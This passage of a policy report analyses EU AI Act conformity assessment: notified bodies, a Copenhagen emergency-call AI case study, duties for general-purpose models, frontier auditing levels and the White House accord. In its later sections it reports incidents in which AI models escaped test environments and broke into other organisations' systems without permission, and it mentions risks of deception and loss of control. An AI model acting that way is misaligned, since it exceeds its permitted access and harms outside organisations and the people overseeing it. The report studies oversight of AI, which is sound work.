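An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its country. It must use the codes in the new Annex XIV to specify which kinds of assessment it wants to carry out and for which types of AI. It must also show that it is competent and has no conflicts of interest.

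The preferred way to show competence is accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks the organisation against an international standard. Jacobs and colleagues report that for Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies favour EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, because the procedure covers more than an audit of management. Jacobs and colleagues agree with this choice. An organisation accredited only to audit management systems would not have shown that it can assess the AI itself.

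If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The new body can start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate.

Many applicants will already be notified bodies for medical devices or other products. The July 2026 amendment is supposed to spare them a second full procedure:

- An organisation can make a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and the authorities assess it in one procedure. Existing notified bodies can use this procedure too.
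- A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and its designation covers all of them.
- Documents from earlier designations can support the new application.
- The authority that designates bodies under the product law also handles the single application, unless the member state chooses another.

BSI welcomed the idea because it could shorten designation and help build capacity faster. But the single application is available only if the relevant product law provides for one, so lawmakers may have to amend each product law first. It also doesn't help an organisation that wants to assess only biometric systems, because no product law is involved.

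Some countries had no authority to apply to. The Future of Life Institute counted nine member states that had designated both their notifying and market surveillance authorities by 17 June 2026. The position was only partly clear in another 12, and six had designated neither.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

Probably very few bodies, if any, had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026. The rules on designation had applied since August 2025, but Team-NB argued that authorities could not start designating bodies until the EU and the member states had adopted further implementing rules. It thought this might happen in early 2027. Any designation would appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

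Team-NB had warned of a shortage before: Taylor (2025), in *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation*, reported in October 2025 that the association expected a lack of reviewers to hold up the AI Act. Its members have an interest in making the problem sound urgent because they would benefit from quick and simple designation, but the history of medical device law suggests they are right to worry.

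In 2017, the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices that required every existing notified body to obtain a new designation. In 2023, lawmakers gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to move older products to the new rules, largely because the notified bodies could not have certified them all in time. By early 2026 there were 53 designated bodies, all of which took part in a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its partners. Even so, the Norwegian notified body DNV told Medical Device Network that capacity was already stretched.

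Manufacturers have also found it hard to predict how long an assessment will take and how much it will cost. The Commission responded in May 2026 with rules that Arnold & Porter's *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (2026) summarises. From 25 February 2027, notified bodies for medical devices will have to keep to these limits:

| Stage | Maximum time |
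|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality management system | 120 days |
| Assessing the product | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days |

The stages take 260 days in total, or about eight and a half months, if they run one after another. The process can take longer because this total excludes the time the manufacturer spends answering questions or correcting faults. It can also be shorter if the body audits the company and assesses the product at the same time.

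A notified body will have to explain what its quote covers and warn the manufacturer before exceeding it by more than 10%, but the rules don't cap the price. Notified bodies will also have to record how long their assessments take and what they cost, and report the figures every year from 2028. Those reports should give a much better idea of what outside assessment costs, but they will come too late for most companies preparing for the AI Act.

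The time limits make the AI Act's timetable tight. A manufacturer of a new AI medical device that needed all 260 days would have to apply by mid-November 2027 to have a certificate on 2 August 2028. If authorities start designating bodies only in early 2027, some manufacturers will have to apply before their notified body is designated. The interim power of existing bodies would help these manufacturers a great deal, provided that it lasts beyond January 2028. Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches anyway, partly because assessments are more complicated without harmonised standards.

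Biometric systems are in a worse position, even though lawmakers singled them out for outside assessment. Their rules start to apply eight months earlier, on 2 December 2027. The interim power doesn't cover them, so a supplier to a private customer needs a body with a full designation under the AI Act. The new time limits don't cover them either, but if a biometric assessment also took 260 days, the stadium company would have to apply by mid-March 2027, perhaps only weeks after the first authority began accepting applications from notified bodies.

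If the missing standards were ready in time, the company could assess the system itself instead of using a notified body. It could also start selling the system before 2 December 2027 and rely on the grace period for existing models. A shortage of notified bodies would therefore give companies a strong reason to launch their biometric systems early.

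## One emergency-call system under both kinds of review

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, their chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so a bystander makes the emergency call, and the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the bystander's description. Dispatchers at the Copenhagen emergency medical service were missing about a quarter of these cases, so the service had a start-up build an AI system that listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest.

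The tool went into regular use in autumn 2020. It makes a good test case because researchers have run a randomised trial of it and a Z-Inspection team has examined it. Annex III of the AI Act also lists systems that evaluate emergency calls, so we can work out what the law would require of the tool.

### How the tool works

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), the report on the inspection, describes a system with two parts. A speech recognition model turns the call into text, and a classifier looks for patterns in the dispatcher's questions and the caller's answers. If the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest rises. If the caller then mentions blue lips, the estimate rises further, and an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen.

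Dispatchers who see an alert are supposed to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. After that, they can follow the alert or ignore it. The tool never indicates that a call is *not* a cardiac arrest.

An earlier version also used background noise, because patients in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp in a distinctive way. But passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor sounded similar and caused many false alarms, so the owners and the start-up decided to give up this good clue and use only the spoken words.

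The owners first tested the tool on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. It recognised 84.1% of the arrests (its sensitivity), while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 72.5%. It was also faster, taking a median of 44 seconds against their 54. But its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly did not flag, was lower, at 97.3% against 98.8% for the dispatchers.

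That difference in specificity looks small, but it matters a great deal because cardiac arrests are so rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest:

| | Tool | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests found | 100 × 84.1% ≈ 84 | 100 × 72.5% ≈ 73 |
| Arrests missed | 16 | 27 |
| False alarms | 9,900 × 2.7% ≈ 267 | 9,900 × 1.2% ≈ 119 |

The tool detects 11 or 12 more cardiac arrests but raises about 148 more false alarms, roughly 13 for each extra arrest detected. Only 84 of its 351 alerts (24%) are correct.

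The owners chose this balance deliberately because a missed arrest is usually fatal. But false alarms also do harm. They can divert ambulances from patients who need them, and chest compressions can break a healthy person's ribs, although a conscious person would probably object before being injured. The inspectors could not find a justification for the exact balance.

### The randomised trial

The test on recordings compared the tool alone with dispatchers alone, but in practice dispatchers use the tool during calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the tool suspected an arrest during a live call, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher the alert or withheld it. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest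 register to check which alerts were correct. They excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who did not see it. This small difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average, so the alerts did not make dispatchers faster either.

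This disappointing result is weaker evidence against the tool than it seems. The trial included only arrests that the tool had detected, which were presumably the easier ones, so even dispatchers without alerts did far better than on the old recordings. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but the control group recognized 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so a useful benefit remains possible.

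The tool was about as accurate on live calls as on recordings, with a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, compared with 77.5% and 99.6% for the dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have increased total ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%, which a city might well accept.

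The trial did not measure whether more patients survived. The owners told the inspectors that measuring this would have required several emergency services or about eight years. The service put the tool into regular use after the trial ended but before the results were published.

### What the inspectors found

The inspection began with about 30 experts in medicine, computer science, ethics, law and social science, who later divided into four working groups. To avoid conflicts of interest, they had no contact with the start-up. They did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they could not examine the model. They relied on the two studies and on workshops with the tool's owners, who were also co-authors of the report. They reproduced the trial's results using anonymised data from its researchers.

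Zicari and colleagues list ten issues, which they call preliminary. The most important is probably that the tool's usefulness was unclear. It recognised cardiac arrests better than dispatchers did, but it had not significantly improved the dispatchers' own recognition.

The inspectors considered several explanations for this but had not tested any of them. Fewer than one in five alerts in the trial were correct, so dispatchers may have become tired of them. Dispatchers also couldn't see what had triggered an alert. The alert may also have been too easy to ignore, perhaps because dispatchers had helped to design it and did not want to feel pressured. The report is inconsistent on this point, since it states elsewhere that dispatchers were not involved in the design.

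They also found that the tool missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was not beside the patient, did not speak Danish or had a strong dialect. The start-up had trained it only on Danish, but some dispatchers also understand English or German. Dispatchers still hear these calls, so the main danger is that they take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is not in cardiac arrest.

The report also describes nine conflicts between values. The hardest is over whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. Because the tool has higher sensitivity than the dispatchers, the inspectors expected more patients to die if dispatchers could ignore its alerts than if they had to obey them. But dispatchers who had to obey would have much less room to use their professional judgment and might still be liable for mistakes.

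The inspectors classified eight of the nine conflicts as true dilemmas, which seems too many. They attributed one of these, the conflict between fairness and accuracy, to bias in the training data. Better data could reduce that bias, as their own recommendations assume, so "dilemma in practice" would have been a more accurate label.

### The recommendations and their effect

Zicari and colleagues made five recommendations:

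1. Show dispatchers what led to an alert.
2. Train the model on more representative data, or warn dispatchers when a call is of a type it handles badly.
3. Involve patients and callers in redesigning the tool.
4. Study how the dispatcher's questions affect the tool's accuracy.
5. Ask the authorities whether the tool needs a CE marking as a medical device.

In their first recommendation, the inspectors suggested that an explanation might include tone of voice or breathing sounds, although the tool used only words. They made five recommendations but did not recommend that the service suspend the tool until someone had shown that it helps. It is surprising that they did not at least discuss suspending it, given their doubts about its usefulness.

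In a later paper, *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), some of the inspectors and the tool's owners examined the first recommendation more closely. They suggest that the tool could highlight the words that contributed most to an alert. A dispatcher could then dismiss an alert that rested on an irrelevant phrase, and take one more seriously if it rested on something they had overlooked. This would combine the tool's higher sensitivity with the dispatcher's higher specificity.

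However, the usual methods only approximate how such a model reaches its result, so an explanation can be wrong. Experiments also suggest that explanations can make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes, possibly because they have more information to process, which is a serious concern during an emergency call. The alternative is to persuade dispatchers with strong evidence from trials. But as Amann and colleagues point out, a trial can produce that evidence only if dispatchers already trust the tool enough to use it.

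It is hard to tell whether the inspection changed anything. Amann and colleagues still described the tool as a black box in 2022. The OECD's *Assessing the trustworthiness of the use of machine learning* (2023), a catalogue entry on the inspection, lists general benefits such as better communication but no change to the tool or its use.

### Which legal route the tool would take

Suppose the start-up first put the same tool on the market in 2029, when all the rules for high-risk systems will apply. The start-up would be the provider and the emergency service would be the deployer. If the service put the tool into use under its own name, the service would be both provider and deployer.

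The tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes the example of an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge how serious it is. The start-up could not avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to the dispatcher, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

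Under the draft guidelines, by contrast, point 5(d) doesn't cover a tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords without evaluating the call. A version of the Copenhagen tool that displayed "blue lips" without an alert might fall outside the rules, even though it would influence the dispatcher in much the same way.

The tool is probably also a medical device, since it helps diagnose a condition in a particular patient. Zicari and colleagues expected it to count as one under the device regulation that has applied since May 2021, although the owners had told them it had no CE marking as a device. That regulation normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body.

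The answer determines who assesses the tool:

| Is it a medical device? | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| No | Annex III, point 5(d) | The start-up alone, through internal control |
| Yes, in a class that requires a notified body | Product law, as well as point 5(d) | A notified body, under device law and the AI Act's requirements together |

In the second row, product law takes priority, according to Recital 18 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

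Because the real tool was already in use and serves a public authority, it would not have to comply until 2 August 2030 unless its design changed significantly. Retraining the model on other languages or adding explanations, as the inspectors advised, might count as such a change. The start-up could then face the legal requirements earlier.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

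The emergency service would have a duty of its own under Article 27 of the AI Act. According to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (EENA is the European Emergency Number Association), public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. They have to do this before they first use the system. The assessment has to describe:

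- the work process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will be in use
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

For the Copenhagen tool, the affected groups would include patients, callers who speak little Danish, and people waiting for an ambulance elsewhere in the city. The start-up may know little about the risk to the last group, since the harm from a false alarm depends on how many ambulances the city has. The service could assess that risk much better.

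The service would send its results to the market surveillance authority but would not need the authority's approval. The service could also reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that Zicari and colleagues believe the tool requires.

Article 27 might not apply if the tool is a medical device, because the article covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III. In one passage, the draft guidelines treat emergency triage systems as high-risk under *either* product law or Annex III. On that reading, classifying the tool as a device would bring in a notified body but remove the service's duty to assess fundamental rights. The better reading is that the duty remains, because Recital 18 assumes that a system can belong to both categories. The Commission should settle this in the final guidelines.

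### The inspection's issues under the AI Act

The table shows whether the AI Act's two assessments would raise each of the inspectors' ten issues.

| Issue | Provider's conformity assessment | Deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Do dispatchers have to follow an alert? | Yes, under human oversight (Article 14) | Yes, under oversight |
| Who can see callers' personal data? | Only as regards the data used to develop the tool (Article 10) | Yes, alongside data protection law |
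| Should patients have consented to the trial? | No | No |
| Do the training data represent all callers? | Yes (Article 10) | Yes, as a risk to particular groups |
| Could false alarms harm patients? | Yes (Articles 9 and 15) | Yes, including patients waiting for an ambulance |
| Can dispatchers understand an alert? | Partly (Articles 13 and 14) | Partly, under oversight |
| Is the tool secure against attacks? | Yes (Article 15) | Only as a possible cause of harm |
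| Is the tool useful? | Not unless it is a medical device | No |
| Did the trial involve diverse patients and dispatchers? | Partly, if the trial data serve as test data (Article 10) | No |
| Is it a medical device, and has anyone properly checked its safety? | Yes, because the answer determines the procedure | No |

On the first issue, the Act goes further than the inspectors, who left open whether dispatchers should have to obey the tool. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output. A rule that dispatchers must follow every alert would be hard to reconcile with this, even if the rule saved lives. Article 14 also specifically addresses the risk of people relying too much on a system, whereas the problem in Copenhagen seems to have been that dispatchers relied on it too little.

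The Act's requirements on data (Article 10) and instructions for deployers (Article 13) would address the language problem well. Article 13 is less helpful on explanations, because the emergency service must be able to interpret the tool's output, but it is unclear whether this requires a reason for every alert or only general information about what the alerts mean.

Neither assessment covers consent to the trial, because both concern the finished system and its use. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers gave written consent but the patients did not, and the regional ethics committee waived ethical approval. The Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which generally require participants' informed consent. A similar trial today might therefore raise the question of whether patients must consent, and the answer would depend on whether an unconscious patient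 counts as a participant.

The most important difference is whether the tool has to help anyone. The start-up could cite a sensitivity of 85% on live calls to meet the accuracy requirement in Article 15. An assessor could argue under Article 9 that no remaining risk is acceptable without some benefit, but the article doesn't require the provider to prove one. An accurate tool that doesn't improve dispatchers' work could therefore pass.

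Medical device law is stricter because it requires a clinical evaluation. A notified body would have to consider the trial's result and might ask for better evidence before issuing a certificate. So whether the tool is a medical device mostly determines whether anyone with legal power asks if it helps patients.

The inspectors noticed that ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers whether they had judged a call correctly. Regular feedback might improve recognition without AI, and might cost less. Neither assessment under the AI Act requires anyone to compare an AI system with an alternative like this. Data protection law comes closest, since a data protection impact assessment must cover whether the use of personal data is necessary and proportionate. The Dutch FRAIA method also covers whether an algorithm's purpose justifies its effects on rights, but the Act doesn't require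 deployers to use it.

The inspectors did not make the comparison either. They went further than the legal assessments by asking how much improvement would justify using the tool and whether it would be worth the cost, but they did not answer these questions.

### Does an inspection complement a legal assessment?

Vetter and colleagues present Z-Inspection as a complement to legal compliance checks. They could mean that the two reviews cover different questions, or that an inspection helps an organisation prepare for the legal assessment.

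The Copenhagen case supports the first meaning quite well. If the tool were assessed only through internal control, the inspection would add the questions about usefulness, alternatives and the patients' part in the trial. The inspection would add less if medical device law applied, because a notified body would examine the clinical evidence anyway.

A conformity assessment would also cover matters that the inspectors could not, such as the technical documentation and the start-up's quality management. Somebody would have to decide whether the tool was a medical device. Zicari and colleagues identified that question, but they called their treatment of legal questions a "plausibility check" that could not replace a proper legal review. Raising that question early could keep a company from choosing the wrong procedure.

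The evidence for the second meaning is weaker. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* suggests that an inspection may "set the stage" for compliance, and some of the findings would clearly help. For example, the start-up could add callers who are not beside the patient to its list of risks and mention them in its instructions. But the inspectors reported to the emergency service and, to protect their independence, had no contact with the start-up, which would need the findings for a conformity assessment. Their work was therefore less useful for compliance unless the service passed the findings on.

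The findings also came too late for this purpose, because the inspectors published them after the tool was in use. The inspectors themselves concluded that independent experts should be able to assess such systems before deployment. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* also acknowledges that there is little evidence on how ethical assessments affect a system's long-term performance. A fair test would compare providers that had an inspection with similar ones that did not, and check whose documentation needed fewer corrections. Nobody can run that test until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

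| | Z-Inspection of the Copenhagen tool | Conformity assessment of the same tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Are the tool and its use trustworthy? | Does the tool meet the legal requirements? |
| **Criteria** | The 2019 ethics guidelines, after the experts had described the issues in their own words | The AI Act and any harmonised standards, plus device law if the tool is a medical device |
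| **Timing** | After the tool went into use | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial modification |
| **Evidence** | Workshops with the owners, two studies and anonymised trial data, but no access to the model | Technical documentation, test results and quality management records; a notified body can also ask for the data and, as a last resort, the model |
| **Output** | Ten issues, nine conflicts between values and five recommendations, all preliminary | A declaration of conformity and a CE marking, with a certificate if a notified body is involved |
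| **Legal effect** | None; the owners may ignore the advice | The provider may not sell the tool without it, and takes responsibility for compliance |

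## Outside assessment of general-purpose models

The Copenhagen tool has one purpose, so an assessor would know which mistakes to count. But one customer may use a large language model to write advertisements and another to screen CVs, and a level of accuracy that suits the first use may be far too low for the second. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose, so they would be hard to apply to a model on its own. The Act therefore requires a conformity assessment for a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model, but not for the model itself.

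Suppose the company with the CV tool builds it on another developer's language model. It has to assess the whole tool, including any bias from the model, although it has probably never seen the model's training data. Article 53 requires the model's provider to tell such customers what the model can and can't do. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for these customers.

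The drawback is that hundreds of companies may have to look for the same flaw separately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit of a company that builds on a model can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. This is a good reason to have outsiders assess models, but the finished system still needs its own assessment, since general tests of a language model will not show how it ranks applicants for a nursing job.

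### What the EU asks of the most capable models

The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

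Article 55 does not require an outsider to check any of this. That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that signs it agrees to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, then decides whether the result is acceptable under criteria it writes itself. This gives it much the same freedom as the CV company choosing its own fairness threshold.

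Two parts of the code limit this freedom. Commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues explain, covers the company's procedures and requires the provider to assign responsibility for checking how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't specify whether employees or an outside firm should do the checking, so an internal audit function would be enough.

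Appendix 3.5 of the code, which deals with the model, does require independent external evaluators to take part in testing for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules, and the provider must give them adequate access. Depending on the test, this can include access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards.

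A provider doesn't need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, a comparison based partly on benchmark results. The second is when the provider has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

The first exception is sensible for a minor update, but benchmarks can miss a new kind of behaviour that an outside evaluator might have found. The second is more worrying because few organisations can test the most capable models, so providers might often be excused. A provider that offered evaluators little time or money could also more easily claim that it had found none. Much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable".

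### Who has signed, and what the Commission has enforced

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quotes its complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer appears on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission expects them to show compliance by other means.

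Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation is more independent than anything in the code of practice, since the provider neither chooses the evaluator nor decides what to test. But the Commission does not have to use this power, and many models may never be evaluated this way.

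These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 providers received a letter, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

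In September, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. As far as is publicly known, enforcement has not gone beyond requests for information. Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* criticism in Brussels that enforcement is too slow and has too few resources.

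### Why a model evaluation is not an audit

Suppose a developer pays an outside firm to test whether its new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and after three weeks the firm reports that it found no evidence of this. This is a model evaluation, and it is useful, but it does not show, for example, whether customers will use the version that the firm tested, whether the developer ran its own tests as it described them, or whether anyone objected to the release and who overruled them.

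Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or an organisation, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. The frontier audit they propose would do both, using information that the company does not publish. A model evaluation can therefore be part of an audit but can't replace it.

So far, outside groups working for developers have mostly evaluated models. Gomez and colleagues list METR's tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's tests for deception and Irregular's tests of hacking skills. They found little evidence that outsiders examine how the developers are run.

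Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditors examine a well-behaved public chatbot, while staff use an internal model with far more permissions.
- The company changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
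- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in small steps as part of an agent.
- The public service is secure, but the model's weights are poorly protected against theft.

The auditors would therefore look at governance and computing hardware as well as models. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may have trained a model without telling the auditors.

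Events in 2026 support the argument for a wide scope. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its models left test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. An outside evaluation limited to the finished product would have missed the cause, which lay partly in how the companies had set up their tests. A certificate before sale, as for high-risk systems, would have come too late, because the incidents happened during testing.

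### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders also need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough estimates of what each would cost:

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors would use | What they might conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
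| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to important systems, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
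| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company keeps to agreed limits, even assuming that it tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A high assurance level means the auditors have good grounds for their conclusion, and that conclusion could be that the company is dangerous. At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but have to assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them. An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors.

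AAL-1 is so limited that it is hard to distinguish from a good model evaluation. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call it an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples, although METR took many of the central facts from Anthropic. Reserving the word "audit" for AAL-2 and above might have been more accurate, because otherwise a company could truthfully advertise three weeks of tests as an audit.

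They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

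An audit also needs a standard to measure a company against. The proposal lists company policies, regulations and industry practice, but there is hardly any industry practice yet. Where no law applies, auditors would mostly check whether a company follows its own policies. Raji and colleagues' framework for internal audits has the same weakness.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government ones, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models. However, they also report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Governments can evidently do some of this work well, and a company has less commercial influence over a public institute than over a firm it pays.

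### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the two-page document, they agreed to what Mascellino describes as four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
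2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. (Its statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker commitment on the board committee's meeting to review compliance, which the companies "will aim to" hold by the same date.

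The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use. The committee could also meet before the auditors have anything to report. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord doesn't set qualifications for the auditors either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole", and in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor also calls for rules on who may do this work. Both work for firms that sell audits and would benefit from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. They are still right about the gap, because a company could hire almost anyone it calls independent.

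It is also unclear what the auditors have to do. The third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company might argue that a short model evaluation is enough. The December statement adds to the confusion by giving the internal team and the external auditor the same task, "to monitor model safety". In the September text, the auditor's job was to check whether the company's controls work. Monitoring is a job for the company's own staff, because an auditor who also did the monitoring would be checking their own work.

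A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, which is fair, since outsiders can at least notice when a company breaks a public promise with a date.

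### The accord and EU third-party assessment

EU rules provide for outside assessment of a general-purpose model under the code of practice, and of certain high-risk systems by a notified body. The accord resembles neither very closely:

| | White House accord | EU code of practice | Notified body under Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What outsiders assess** | Whether the company's controls work | The model's systemic risks | The system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management |
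| **Criteria** | Not specified; the companies write their own minimum standards | The provider's own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's terms | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
| **Who may do it** | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluators with relevant expertise | A body designated by a member state, or a public authority |
| **Access** | Not specified | Adequate for the tests, if necessary including the model's internal workings | Training and test data, and the model as a last resort |
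| **Timing** | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | As part of the risk assessment before release, unless an exception applies | Before sale, with periodic audits afterwards |
| **Result** | Reports to a board committee | Evidence for the provider's risk assessment | A certificate or a refusal |
| **If the company does not comply** | No penalty | The Commission can act if the provider has broken the AI Act | The provider may not sell the system |

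The accord is better than the code in one respect, because its external auditor has to look at the company's controls. The code requires outsiders only for tests of the model and lets employees check the procedures. As written, the accord is therefore closer to the audit that Brundage and colleagues have in mind, but they also wanted a public body to supervise the auditors, and the accord does not provide for one.

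Companies that have signed both the accord and the code could probably combine their obligations. An external auditor's report on the controls, written for the board committee, might also serve as the assurance that commitment 8 requires. Meta signed the accord but not the code, so it has promised Washington an outside auditor but has not promised Brussels outside evaluators. Amazon and Microsoft signed only the code.

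Only the notified body can keep a product off the market by withholding approval, and it has no role in the release of a general-purpose model. An auditor under the accord or an evaluator under the code can warn the developer that a model is dangerous, but the developer decides whether to release it. In the EU, the Commission can intervene if it learns of the problem.

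## Independence of the reviewer

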